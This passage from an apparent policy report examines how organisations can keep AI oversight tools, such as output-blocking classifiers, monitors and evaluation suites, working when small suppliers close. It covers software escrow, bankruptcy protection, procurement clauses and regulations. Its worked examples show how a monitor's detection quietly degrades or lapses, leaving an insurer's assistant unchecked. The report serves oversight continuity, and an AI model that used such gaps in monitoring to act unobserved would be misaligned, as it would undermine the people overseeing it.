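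If the responsible official leaves and nobody takes over, the web page stays up, and a resident who finds ten systems on it can't tell whether the city uses only ten or stopped updating the list two years ago. A date beside each entry would help, as would a yearly statement from each department that its list is complete. The British assessment of old IT systems had the same weakness until the technology department explained in its letter how old the data were.

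Testing programmes are probably easier to lose than registers because they need specialists and new tests. The clearest documented near miss is Inspect Evals' 2025 funding shortfall, which donors partly covered.

### How far the comparison goes

The loss of knowledge is the problem that applies most directly to AI oversight. The Police National Computer worked well while the number of people who could repair it fell, and a company's log store or evaluation suite could also keep working as fewer people know how to fix it. AI models can now read and rewrite old code, which should make a shortage of COBOL programmers less serious than it was a few years ago, but they can't recover the reasons for a decision if nobody recorded them.

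Short contracts are another shared weakness, but a threatened AI tool may have less chance of rescue. CISA acted within hours of a public outcry from the security industry, which uses CVE worldwide. A test library with a few dozen institutional users would attract much less attention. Its maintainers might also leave before the money runs out, since engineers who can't count on a job in three months will look for another one.

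It is also unclear in both settings who is responsible. CISA pays for CVE, MITRE runs it, and the board advises but cannot read the contract. Inspect Evals likewise lists one organisation as its author while another maintains it. When something goes wrong, users of either may lose time working out who has the authority to fix it.

The long lives of government systems are a much poorer guide to how long AI monitoring tools will last. A tax agency has to keep collecting taxes, so it will pay to run a 50-year-old system until it has a replacement. An AI start-up has no such duty and can close its service within three months, as Neptune did. Government work also changes more slowly. A criminal record has kept much the same form since 1974, but a monitor for AI agents may miss new kinds of attack within months of its last update.

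Replacing an AI tool should usually be easier as well. The Police National Computer holds decades of records and has to serve 43 forces while the Home Office builds its successor. The insurer could run two content classifiers side by side for a few weeks and then switch. Replacing its log store would be closer to the Home Office's problem, because the store holds years of records that auditors may need.

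The study of cancelled systems shows how to judge the cancellation of an oversight tool, though it doesn't give a failure rate for suppliers and most of its cases concern systems that oversight is meant to check, rather than oversight tools. A company might drop a monitor because it rarely detects anything, or because it keeps detecting things that managers would prefer not to hear about, and the company could announce both decisions in the same words. Baden-Württemberg had an outside review to support its decision. A company that drops a monitor could likewise ask an outsider to compare the monitor's last few months of alerts with what the replacement detects in the same traffic.

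## Software escrow and its limits

Agencies that lost 18F could often at least keep its code. A company that buys a closed tool usually gets only a program it can run, or access to a hosted service, and can't repair either. In software escrow, a third party holds a supplier's source code (the version programmers can read and change) and releases it to customers if specified events occur. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* compares the running program to a restaurant meal and the source code to its recipe. If the restaurant closes, any skilled chef can make the dish from the recipe, but a software customer would still have to find programmers who can work with the released code.

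### How an escrow agreement works

An escrow agreement is between a supplier, a customer and an escrow agent, which stores the deposit and handles requests for its release. Escode, a British agent, employs 275 people and has over 9,000 customers, according to TDR Capital (2026), the private equity firm that bought it in May.

*Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), from Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, includes contract wording that shows what a full deposit contains: the source code; a list, with version numbers, of every tool and script developers need to build and test it; and documentation that would let an outsider maintain the software "without the aid of Supplier". Many two-person companies would struggle to write such documentation because their founders have never had to explain the code to anyone.

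The contract also sets how often the supplier must update the deposit. Under the standard agreements of NCC Group, Escode's former owner, suppliers had 30 days to make the first deposit, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Some agents now copy the supplier's files every day. Frequent updates matter for AI tools. At LiteLLM's pace in 2026, a three-month-old deposit would have been about ten release lines behind.

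Escrow agents offer several levels of verification and charge more for higher levels. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* describes the lowest level, which checks that the files open, contain no viruses and don't need a missing password. In a test build, the agent turns the source code into a working program. Escode offers test builds in the supplier's environment or in a clean one, and also offers to rebuild the full production system. A clean environment is a better test because a build on the supplier's computers can succeed by using a file that is missing from the deposit.

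| Level | What a pass establishes | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| File check | The agent can open and list the files | Build instructions, or much of the code |
| Test build | The source code produces a program | Cloud settings, data and anything else the program needs while running |
| Full deployment | The whole system runs away from the supplier | The knowledge to update it |

Escode's *Independent Build Verification* says that its consultant documents every step of the rebuild, including any fixes. That record may be more useful than the supplier's own instructions because an outsider has already followed those steps successfully.

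Out-Law (2010) reports that NCC's standard contract had four release conditions: the supplier goes out of business, chooses to stop trading, fails to carry out its maintenance duties, or transfers its rights in the software to a company that doesn't take on the escrow obligations. VITA's wording also allows release after 60 days without the promised support. These conditions may not cover a solvent company that sells itself and shuts down its product with notice, as Neptune did. If the contract let the supplier end the service, ending it might not count as a failure to maintain. A customer of an AI start-up should therefore ask for product withdrawal to be listed as a separate release condition.

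When a customer requests a release, the agent forwards the request to the supplier, which has a fixed period to object. An escrow agent interviewed for Al Tamimi's *Software escrow* says that an independent expert may settle any dispute. Few cases get that far by the industry's own figures. Escode's *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked* (2021) reports that 0.688% of releases over two decades went to arbitration. That figure leaves out customers who gave up or settled. Many releases also follow a supplier's closure, when there may be nobody left to object, whereas an active supplier accused of poor maintenance is much more likely to contest the release.

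After the code is released, the customer's licence determines what the customer may do with it. VITA's wording grants a permanent, free licence and lets the agency show the code to an outside support company. A customer with few engineers needs the right to share the code in this way. Some licences allow the customer only to correct errors, which might not include retraining a classifier to detect new attacks.

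### How often customers get a deposit, and whether it works

Most of the available figures on how often escrow deposits are released come from escrow companies. In 2008, an NCC director said the company released no more than about 50 deposits a year from 8,000 agreements, or about 0.6%. NCC reported 150% more releases in 2009, during the recession, but wouldn't disclose the number. Out-Law calculates that the 2009 number would be about 125, or 1.6% of agreements, if the 2008 figure was 50. Over ten years, a customer would have about a 6% chance of a release at the lower rate and about a 15% chance at the higher one.

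Both rates are below the 2.7% of popular npm packages that maintainers abandon each year. Companies mostly seek escrow for expensive business software, whose suppliers are probably more stable than volunteer projects. Some customers of a failed supplier will replace its product without asking for the code. The figures are also too old to be a reliable guide to AI start-ups.

Verification results are worse. Escode's *Escrow verification services FAQ* carries undated figures from Iron Mountain, an escrow company whose business NCC later bought:

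- Over 76% of the deposits sent for analysis were incomplete.
- 92% of those examined needed more input from the developer before the code would compile.
- 38% had no instructions for configuring or building the software.

Iron Mountain sold these tests, so it had a reason to publicise the failures. The deposits customers chose to test may also have differed from the rest. But even if the true share needing the developer's help was half as high, it would still be 46%, and customers normally open a deposit when the developer is no longer available to help.

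AI coding agents have probably made some of these gaps easier to fill. An agent can often work out a missing build step by reading the code and trying alternatives, which used to take an engineer days. But it can't reconstruct a lost password or the exact weights of a missing model.

Testing lets the supplier fix a faulty deposit while still in business. VITA's wording requires the supplier to correct any faults and the agent to repeat the tests until the deposit passes. A good share of Escode's customers evidently pay for some testing. In the year to September 2025, Escode earned £43.0 million from escrow contracts and £23.5 million from verification, according to NCC Group. Those totals don't show how many deposits had a test build, since a few large customers could account for much of the money.

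### The supplier's insolvency

Customers may want escrow in case a supplier goes bankrupt, but bankruptcy can also interfere with the release of the escrowed material. In 1985, a US appeals court ruled that Richmond Metal Finishers, a bankrupt company, could reject a technology licence it had granted to Lubrizol. Rejecting a contract means no longer performing it, which bankruptcy law allows if it benefits the bankrupt company. Lubrizol lost the right to use the technology and was left with a claim for money against a company that couldn't pay all its debts. The court acknowledged that such rulings could discourage customers from dealing with businesses in financial trouble.

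Congress changed the rule in 1988 with *Public Law 100-506*, which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the bankruptcy trustee rejects a customer's licence, the customer can either treat the contract as ended and claim damages, or keep its rights to the intellectual property as they existed just before the bankruptcy case began. These rights last for the rest of the contract and any extension the customer is entitled to.

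A customer that keeps its rights must continue paying royalties and can't deduct from them any money the supplier owes it. In return, the trustee must hand over any material the contract promises and must not stop the customer from getting it from others, such as an escrow agent. The section also protects rights under "any agreement supplementary to" the licence. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) says this phrase covers escrow agreements, and the Senate report that Raymond quotes supports that interpretation.

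The protection doesn't cover future work. FindLaw's *Protecting Your Intellectual Property License in Bankruptcy* lists maintenance and upgrades among the things a customer loses. A customer could therefore pay the full fee for a monitor that nobody updates, so it should try to negotiate separate prices for the licence and support.

The wording of the release conditions also matters, since section 365(e) of the same code voids most contract terms that change a party's rights solely because the other party is bankrupt. Raymond explains that this provision may conflict with section 365(n) if bankruptcy is the only condition for release, and suggests using rejection of the licence or a serious failure to maintain the software instead. VITA's wording lists bankruptcy as a condition, but it also lists the 60 days without support, so an agency has another condition to rely on.

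Customers also have to be careful about ending a contract on their own. Raymond describes a 1987 case in which a buyer had to pay punitive damages for ending its contract with a bankrupt computer supplier without first asking the court's permission.

For AI tools, protection under section 365(n) depends largely on whether the contract is a licence. According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, the section probably covers a licence to model weights that the supplier has kept as a trade secret, but may not cover a contract for access to a service. Cooley's *A Reminder Of The Limits Of Section 365(n) Protection*, discussing a New Hampshire court decision, warns that the section gives less protection when an agreement's central purpose isn't to license technology. Courts haven't yet settled how the section applies to model weights.

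An insurer that rents a hosted classifier should ask for an explicit licence to its code and weights. The licence should take effect when the parties sign, even if the insurer may use it only after the escrow agent releases the material. A promise to grant a licence later is weaker, because the supplier may be bankrupt by then.

German law gives customers less protection. Taylor Wessing's *Consequences and contractual options* explains that the administrator of an insolvent supplier can end a licence agreement, after which the customer loses its right to use the software and can only claim compensation. Baker McKenzie's *What does the applicable law provide* notes an exception for licences that both sides have fully performed, but a subscription with monthly fees probably would not qualify. Several attempts to pass a law protecting licences have failed.

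In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a software customer keeps the rights of use it has already acquired even if the administrator ends the contract, according to *Open Source in der Insolvenz*. That is another reason to obtain the licence at the start. Even so, an insurer with a German supplier could receive a working copy of a classifier and still have to argue about its right to run the classifier.

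### Cloud accounts, data and credentials

A hosted service needs its source code and the servers, databases, network rules and connections to other companies' services that the supplier has set up. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* covers system images (ready-made copies of a server), deployment scripts and the database that holds the customer's data. Grey Matter's *Escrow as a Service (EaaS) Scale* describes an NCC service that also copies the configuration and the code that sets up the cloud infrastructure.

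With these materials, a customer can build a new copy of the service in its own cloud account, which may take weeks. Taking over the running system is faster, but the customer or the escrow agent needs administrator credentials to the supplier's cloud account. Many suppliers serve all their customers from one system, so a customer that took over the account could read other companies' data. A small supplier can avoid this by giving each customer a separate environment, though that costs more to run and maintain.

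Credentials also go out of date. When LiteLLM replaced its keys after the March 2026 attack, any old ones in escrow would have stopped working. The escrow agent should test access regularly, because otherwise nobody will notice that a deposited password has stopped working until someone needs it. An escrow agent that holds live credentials for many suppliers is also an attractive target for attackers.

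Someone also has to pay for the cloud services that the software runs on. UKCloud, a cloud provider for British public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* reports that the Cabinet Office provided £20 million in working capital to keep services running while customers left, and that they had left by February 2023. Copies of UKCloud's software would not have covered that cost. A private company that relies on a small AI supplier can't expect a government to provide such funding, so its agreement should let it pay the supplier's cloud provider directly.

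### A deposit for a hosted classifier

Suppose a two-person company runs a hosted classifier for the insurer. The classifier reads each answer the claims assistant drafts and blocks those that reveal another customer's data or promise a payment the policy doesn't cover. To build it, the company licensed a model from a larger developer and trained it further on thousands of labelled answers.

The insurer wants a deposit from which it could run the classifier and keep it up to date:

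| Part of the deposit | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers produced by training | There is nothing to run, and retraining produces a different classifier |
| Thresholds | The insurer gets a score for each answer but doesn't know which scores to block |
| Training and test data | Engineers can't retrain the classifier properly or check its accuracy |
| Labelling rules | New examples get labels that conflict with the old ones |
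| Serving code | The gateway can't reach the classifier, or sends it text in the wrong format |
| Update procedure | Nobody knows which steps and tests a new version requires |
| Rights to third-party models | The insurer has the weights but may not be allowed to use them |

An ordinary escrow agreement could miss several of these. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, from a company that sells escrow, says standard agreements don't typically address model weights, training data or prompt libraries. A deposit could therefore include all the source code but not the classifier itself.

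Even a missing threshold can make the classifier useless. Suppose the supplier blocked answers that scored above 0.9, which blocked 0.1% of harmless answers. If the insurer doesn't know this and picks 0.5, the classifier might block 2% of them. At a million harmless answers a day, it would block about 20,000 instead of 1,000, and managers would soon want to switch it off.

The rights to the underlying model may be harder to obtain than any of the files. Baker Donelson notes that many licences for such models aren't transferable, and that even licences for open-weight models can restrict their use. Morency (2026) argues that AI assets in a bankruptcy should be analysed as bundles of interdependent parts. An escrow agent can't release rights the supplier never had, so the insurer should ask the larger developer for a licence of its own while the supplier is still in business.

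Training data can cause a similar problem. Some of the labelled answers may come from the supplier's other customers, whose contracts or privacy rights prevent the supplier from sharing them. The insurer might then get only its own examples and end up with a weaker classifier after retraining.

To verify this deposit, the escrow agent should compare the rebuilt classifier with the live one, for example by running both on the same 1,000 answers and checking that the scores match. This comparison would probably reveal if the deposit contained last year's weights, which a successful build alone would not. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* offers a monthly check that documents which parts are present and, on a more advanced plan, a rebuild. A customer that buys only the monthly check learns that a file of weights exists, but not whether it works.

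### When nobody who built it is left

Now suppose that all seven parts are in the deposit and have passed every test when the supplier suddenly closes. The release takes two weeks because of the objection period, and the insurer's engineers take two more to get the classifier running. During those four weeks, 28 million answers reach customers unchecked if the gateway fails open, or the claims assistant is out of service if it fails closed. Escrow can't cover this gap, so the insurer needs another check it can switch on immediately.

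Once the copy is running, it works about as well as before. A few months later, the insurer moves its assistant to a newer model, which phrases its answers differently. The share of bad answers the classifier catches falls from 95% to 80%. If the assistant drafts 1,000 bad answers a day, the number that get through rises from 50 to 200. The classifier still scores 95% on the test set in the deposit, because that set contains only the old model's answers.

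An engineer who suspects a problem can collect new answers and have people label them. The labelling rules require blocking any promise of payment that the policy doesn't cover, but don't specify whether "your claim looks likely to succeed" counts as a promise. One of the founders used to decide such cases, partly from memory of earlier complaints. Without the founder, two labellers may decide differently and give the classifier contradictory training examples.

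The insurer could try to hire one of the founders. More than half of the companies that Escode asked about recent releases had hired former programmers of the failed supplier, though Escode doesn't say how many it asked. Escode presents this as reassurance for customers who worry that they lack the expertise to use the code, but the hiring also suggests that the code was often not enough. After a two-person supplier closes, all its customers will want the same two people, who may already have joined an AI developer that pays more than any insurer would.

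The insurer can prepare by sending one of its engineers to work with the supplier through a full update, from collecting examples to releasing the new version. The engineer will see decisions that nobody thought to write down. This may take a couple of weeks a year, and the insurer has to repeat it if the engineer leaves.

### Open-source tools

Users of an open-source tool already have its code and the right to change it, so an escrow agent would have nothing extra to release. They should still save the exact version they use and its dependencies, because a repository or download page can disappear. Escrow can be useful for the closed features that some vendors sell on top of an open-source product.

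Escrow can give customers a supplier's code, but not people to maintain it. Ingress NGINX closed for lack of maintainers even though its code was public. Escrow would only have given its users another copy of the code, when they needed people willing to take over the project or maintain a fork.

The same applies to an evaluation suite such as Inspect Evals. A company that depends on one would protect its continuity better by paying for an engineer's time than by paying an escrow agent to store the code.

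### Whether it is worth the cost

VITA estimates that an escrow agreement costs roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year and says the customer normally pays. It recommends escrow for technology that is critical and hard to replace, but not for off-the-shelf packaged software. It also warns that a supplier's size and reputation do not guarantee continued support.

Suppose the insurer thinks its classifier's supplier has a 5% chance of closing in a given year, and pays $1,500 a year for an untested deposit. If only 8% of such deposits compile without the developer's help, as Iron Mountain's figures imply, escrow provides usable code in 0.4% of years. To pay for itself, it would have to save the insurer $375,000 each time it provides usable code.

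A tested deposit costs more than an untested one but is much more likely to work, which makes it the better purchase in this example. If yearly test builds raise the total cost to $10,000 a year and the chance of success to 70%, escrow provides usable code in 3.5% of years and has to save about $286,000 each time to cover its cost. The chance of closure, the cost of testing and the 70% are assumptions, and the insurer should replace them with its own estimates.

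Either way, the saving has to be large. If the insurer could switch to a competing classifier for $100,000, it should skip escrow and spend the money on keeping the competitor's product ready. Escrow makes more sense for a classifier that the supplier has trained on years of the insurer's own claims, or for a log store whose records only the supplier's software can read.

Escrow also takes up the supplier's time. Suppose preparing a customer's deposit and answering the agent's questions takes one employee one week a year. If ten customers each want their own agreement, a two-person company loses about 11% of its working time, some of which it would otherwise spend fixing the product. A single deposit covering all the customers would reduce this to about 1%.

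The work can help a small supplier even if no customer needs the code. When an outsider tries to build the software and gets stuck, the founders find out what only they know and can write it down. A customer can get much of this benefit without an escrow agent by having its own engineer attempt the build once a year under a confidentiality agreement. The customer could make this part of its exit plan.

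The escrow agent is also a supplier, and there are few to choose from. TDR Capital calls Escode one of "a small number of credible" providers for large companies. Some of Escode's customers began with Iron Mountain and moved to NCC when it bought Iron Mountain's escrow business. Their agent changed owners again in May 2026. Customers should keep their own copies of the agreement and every test report, and check after each sale of the agent that it can still open the deposit.

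## Procurement terms that protect continuity

Besides escrow, a buyer can use the contract to require disclosure of who maintains and funds the tool, notice of changes, regular copies of the buyer's records and help with moving to a competitor. Suppliers can grant most of these rights at little expense. But a supplier that has run out of money is unlikely to keep its promises, so the most useful terms are those the buyer can use without the supplier's help.

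### What a buyer can ask for

The buyer should ask who published the last ten releases, because a staff list doesn't show who could keep a tool running. It can also ask how many months the supplier's money will last and what share of its income comes from its largest customer or funder. These answers go out of date, so the contract should require an update every quarter, and an immediate one if a key person leaves.

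A list of dependencies should cover hosted models and cloud services as well as code libraries. A monitor that calls another company's model stops working when that company retires the model, which can happen quickly. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, as Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. A supplier whose monitor used that model had two months to choose a replacement, adjust it and warn its customers.

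The contract should also define when a notice period ends. OpenAI gave users of its Evals product 180 days' notice of the shutdown, but its *Deprecations* lists 31 October, a month before the shutdown, as the date when existing tests would become read-only. Users could change their tests for only 150 of the 180 days.

If a supplier changes the model inside a monitor, the buyer can't tell from notice alone whether the new version works. Zava recommends a period in which both versions are available, so that the buyer can run the same cases through each and still reject the replacement. The buyer needs its own test cases ready before that period starts.

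Change-of-control terms set out what happens if a company is sold. They protect whichever party can invoke them, which may be the supplier rather than the customer. OpenAI could invoke such a term in its contract to supply models to Cursor, a coding tool. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it would end the supply, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that these 76 days were the longest notice the contract provided, and that OpenAI doubted SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

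An insurer could lose a monitor in the same way if the monitor uses one AI developer's model and a rival of that developer buys the monitor's supplier. The insurer should therefore ask about the change-of-control terms in the supplier's own contracts, and seek the right to end its contract with the supplier without penalty for a year after the supplier is sold.

The remaining terms cover how the buyer can leave the supplier. The supplier should export logs in an open, documented format that other software can read, and include the settings and reviewers' decisions along with the alerts. The buyer also needs a tested exit plan for leaving without losing the function the tool provides. The plan will often name a second source, such as a competing monitor that the buyer has already approved and connected.

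### Federal purchases in the United States

US agencies have to include some of these terms when they buy AI. The main policy is the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It binds agencies directly and vendors only through their contracts. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. It does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

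The memo probably covers most oversight tools that an agency buys for its own AI. Its definition of an AI system includes tools made primarily for developing or implementing AI, and many monitors are themselves AI. However, the memo exempts agencies' work on tests for the public or the whole government. It would still cover similar tests that an agency bought for its own benefits chatbot.

Agencies must include contract terms that make it affordable to switch vendors. These terms can require the vendor to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, or give the agency rights to code produced under the contract. Agencies should also ensure that the components needed to "operate and monitor" an AI system remain available for as long as they may be needed. If an agency plans to run a chatbot for five years, it should plan for the chatbot's monitor to be available for all five.

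Vendors must also give agencies the access and time to run independent tests on data the vendor can't see. Agencies need only consider requiring notice of new AI features, and the memo doesn't require vendors to disclose key people or funders, or to give notice of a closure.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has added more specific terms for large language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued its clause as a deviation from its normal regulations, which let officials use it before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

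The clause applies to products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must pass its terms on to certain subcontractors, including those that carry out "operation and monitoring" of the model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause therefore probably covers a hosted monitor that reads an agency's chatbot traffic, even if the monitor's maker has no contract with the agency. It probably doesn't cover an evaluation suite that a contractor runs on invented questions before delivery.

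Zava describes the agency's main rights. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The agency can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. If the contractor discovers that a change has weakened guardrails or made answers less truthful, it must tell the agency within seven days.

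A 30-day comparison can miss a moderate loss of accuracy. If investigators confirm ten bad payments a day, the comparison will have 300 examples. If the old monitor catches 90% of them and the new one 80%, the difference will probably be clear. A fall to 85% could easily be mistaken for chance, and would be even harder to detect in a 15-day comparison. Adding old cases with known answers would help.

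These rights offer less protection when a supplier closes. "Reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and a supplier that is closing may have no new version to offer. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days, but it can't postpone the retirement. The June draft also required 30 days' notice of planned material changes and export in open formats (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). But Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the same draft let contractors keep source code and model weights secret, so an agency that wanted escrow would have had to negotiate it separately.

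One privacy protection could make it harder for an agency to leave a supplier. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned model weights, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. If the contractor trained a monitor on the agency's records, the agency could lose both the monitor and its alert history by forgetting to ask for a copy.

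### Financial firms in the EU and Britain

If the insurer operates in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires it to prepare for a supplier's failure. DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies (EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*), and it has applied since 17 January 2025 (EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022)). Its rules extend to digital services supplied on a continuing basis, so they include a hosted monitor.

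Stricter duties apply if the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A gate on claims payments would probably qualify, but a yearly test of an assistant that helps staff write newsletters probably wouldn't.

All such contracts must set out each side's rights and duties in one written document, as Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) shows. They must also ensure that the firm gets its data back in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes. For critical functions, the supplier must keep the service running during a transition period. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the requirement that the firm's exit strategy allow for the supplier's possible failure.

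*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (European Commission, 2024) sets more detailed duties. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the insurer must assess whether the supplier has adequate "financial, human and technical resources" and whether it uses subcontractors. To assess a three-person company, the insurer would almost certainly have to ask about its key engineers and funders, although the regulation doesn't oblige the supplier to name them. The insurer must also consider how easily it could move the service elsewhere, and must keep enough expertise in-house to oversee the supplier. It needs a documented exit plan for each of these contracts, which it must periodically review and test.

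These contract rules depend on a supplier signing a contract, but an insurer that downloads Inspect has no contract with its maintainers. The insurer still has to manage the risk, and a companion standard requires financial firms to track the open-source libraries used in services that support critical functions.

EU supervisors can also examine some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A very small monitoring company is unlikely to qualify, because designation depends on how many financial firms rely on a supplier and how important those firms are. Supervisors may therefore examine the cloud provider that hosts a monitor but leave customers to check the company that makes it.

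British banks and insurers have similar obligations. The Prudential Regulation Authority's outsourcing policy, SS2/21, in force since March 2022, calls for firms to prepare and test exit plans for material outsourcing. These plans should cover both planned exits and "stressed exits", such as when a supplier becomes insolvent. The regulator also expects proportionate controls over other important suppliers, so an insurer can't avoid scrutiny of an important hosted monitoring tool by classifying it as a software purchase.

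Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. They bind only suppliers that the Treasury designates. Those suppliers must, among other things, plan for an orderly end to the services on which the financial system depends. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any. As in the EU, a small maker of oversight tools is unlikely to be designated.

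### The EU's AI and cybersecurity laws

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act applies outside finance too. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers of tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The preamble mentions testing and evaluation among the purposes of such tools, so the rule can cover a commercial evaluation suite. It can also cover a monitor built into the system.

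The insurer's claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a model that sets people's health insurance premiums is. If it built that model and bought a commercial suite to test it, the insurer could use Article 25(4) to insist on documentation of the scoring method. The article doesn't specify a notice period for closure, so the insurer would still have to negotiate one.

The article exempts anyone who makes tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Inspect's maintainers therefore don't have to sign an agreement with each company that uses it to test a high-risk system. Without the exemption, many volunteers would probably stop publishing their work. But companies that rely on free tests still have to meet their own duties under the Act, and they have no legal right to the maintainers' help.

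The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. A buyer can ask for the same written commitments before the duty begins.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating product abandonment. Manufacturers that sell software or digital devices in the EU must generally handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They must also keep a list of components, including at least the direct dependencies. A manufacturer that is going out of business must warn users beforehand, as far as it can.

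This Act would normally cover a monitor that the insurer buys and runs on its own machines, but not a purely hosted one. It does, however, cover a remote service that a product needs in order to work. The vendor of a hosted monitor, which is the most able to cut customers off suddenly, may therefore not have to provide five years of support.

The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A nonprofit that maintains an evaluation library could qualify, but an individual volunteer couldn't. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain attacks and flaws. They face no fines and have no duty to provide support for a fixed period, so a steward that runs out of money can stop providing it. Under the Act's timetable, reporting duties began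 on 11 September 2026 and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

### A contract for a hosted monitor

Suppose the insurer hires a six-person company to check each payment its claims assistant proposes, and they agree on the eight terms below. On 1 March, the company announces that it will shut down on 31 May. That gives the insurer 91 days, about as long as Neptune's customers had.

| Term, in plain words | What it does in this closure |
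|---|---|
| Tell us every quarter how many people can release a new version and how many months your money will last | The December report showed five months of money, so an attentive insurer was already preparing |
| Keep an up-to-date list of the libraries, hosted models and cloud services you use | The insurer can check whether its backup relies on the same ones |
| Give us 180 days' notice before you close the service or make it read-only | The supplier breaks this promise and probably can't pay compensation |
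| When you change the model, run both versions for 30 days | No help, because there is no new version |
| If you are sold, let us leave without penalty for a year, and bind the new owner to this contract | No help, because nobody has bought the company |
| Copy our alerts, settings and reviewers' decisions to our storage every night, in an open format | The insurer already has its records |
| Help us run the backup in your place for one week a year | Staff have practised the switch and fixed the problems they found |
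| Let us send the same traffic to a competitor and compare the results | The insurer can start the comparison at once |

Suppose an unprepared insurer needs five weeks to find a replacement, six for legal and security reviews, three to connect it and four to run it beside the old monitor. That is 126 days, 35 more than the 91 it has. If the assistant makes 5,000 payments a day and the gateway fails open, 175,000 payments go through unchecked in those 35 days. A prepared insurer needs only the four weeks of running the two monitors side by side, so it finishes with 63 days to spare.

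The exported records make that comparison more useful because the insurer can run last year's confirmed bad payments through the backup and count how many it catches. This test won't reveal bad payments that the old monitor missed and nobody found later, so investigators should also check a random sample of payments that both monitors allowed.

The supplier's engineers might find new jobs within two weeks of the announcement. The nightly copies and the backup would still be there, but the supplier probably couldn't keep any promise to help with the move. The insurer could offer to pay the engineers to stay until the end of May. If the supplier is already insolvent, the insurer would need to arrange this with whoever is in charge of the insolvency.

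A backup is worth paying for if it prevents losses greater than its cost. If it costs $20,000 a year and the supplier has a 5% chance of closing in any year, the insurer spends an average of $400,000 on the backup for each closure. If 0.2% of payments are wrong, the monitor catches 90% of those, and each wrong payment costs $1,500, then a closure that leaves 175,000 payments unchecked would lose the insurer about $472,500, slightly more than it spends on the backup.

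It may be cheaper for the insurer to lower the assistant's payment limit during the gap and have staff approve anything larger. That would slow some claims, but it doesn't require a second vendor. The insurer should still practise the plan for a day to check that it has enough staff to approve the payments.

### The burden on small suppliers

Demands like these could exclude the small specialists that buyers need. Industry groups have made a similar argument about GSA's clause. PSC, an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the June draft and reduce compliance burdens that could be disproportionate (PSC, 2026). After GSA issued the final version, the Alliance for Digital Innovation said parts of it could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Both groups represent companies that would benefit from lighter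 rules, and neither statement gives a cost per supplier.

Cybersecurity certification takes up a larger share of revenue for small suppliers than for large ones. In its 2024 rule for defence contractors, known as CMMC, the US Defense Department estimated that a standard outside assessment and the yearly confirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, excluding the cost of the security measures themselves. The small company would pay about $35,000 a year, which is 7% of revenue if it sells $500,000 of software a year. For a larger company with $50 million in annual sales, the share is less than 0.1%.

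There is also some evidence that small companies have been leaving government markets. GAO found that the number of small businesses with Defense Department contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, while spending on them rose. Compliance costs are only one possible cause, since the department was also combining purchases into larger contracts. GSA began making direct deals with suppliers of AI and other software through its OneGov programme in April 2025, but Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported the first with a small business only in October 2026. This delay is weak evidence about compliance costs, because the programme initially concentrated on the largest software companies.

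Liability can matter more to a small supplier than paperwork. After a termination for cause, GSA's final clause caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system at 25% of the affected order, or up to $50,000 on a $200,000 order. A large vendor would easily absorb that cost, but it could put a two-person company out of business and end service to all its other customers.

One answer is to match suppliers' duties to the risk. GSA did some of this after companies complained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those worried that the June draft might exclude open-source AI. The final clause exempts open-source components and fully open models from its rules on foreign control, but not models released only as weights. It also passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle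 government data. The EU's standard for financial firms likewise calls for proportionate checks, so an insurer could ask much less of a supplier of yearly tests than of one that approves payments.

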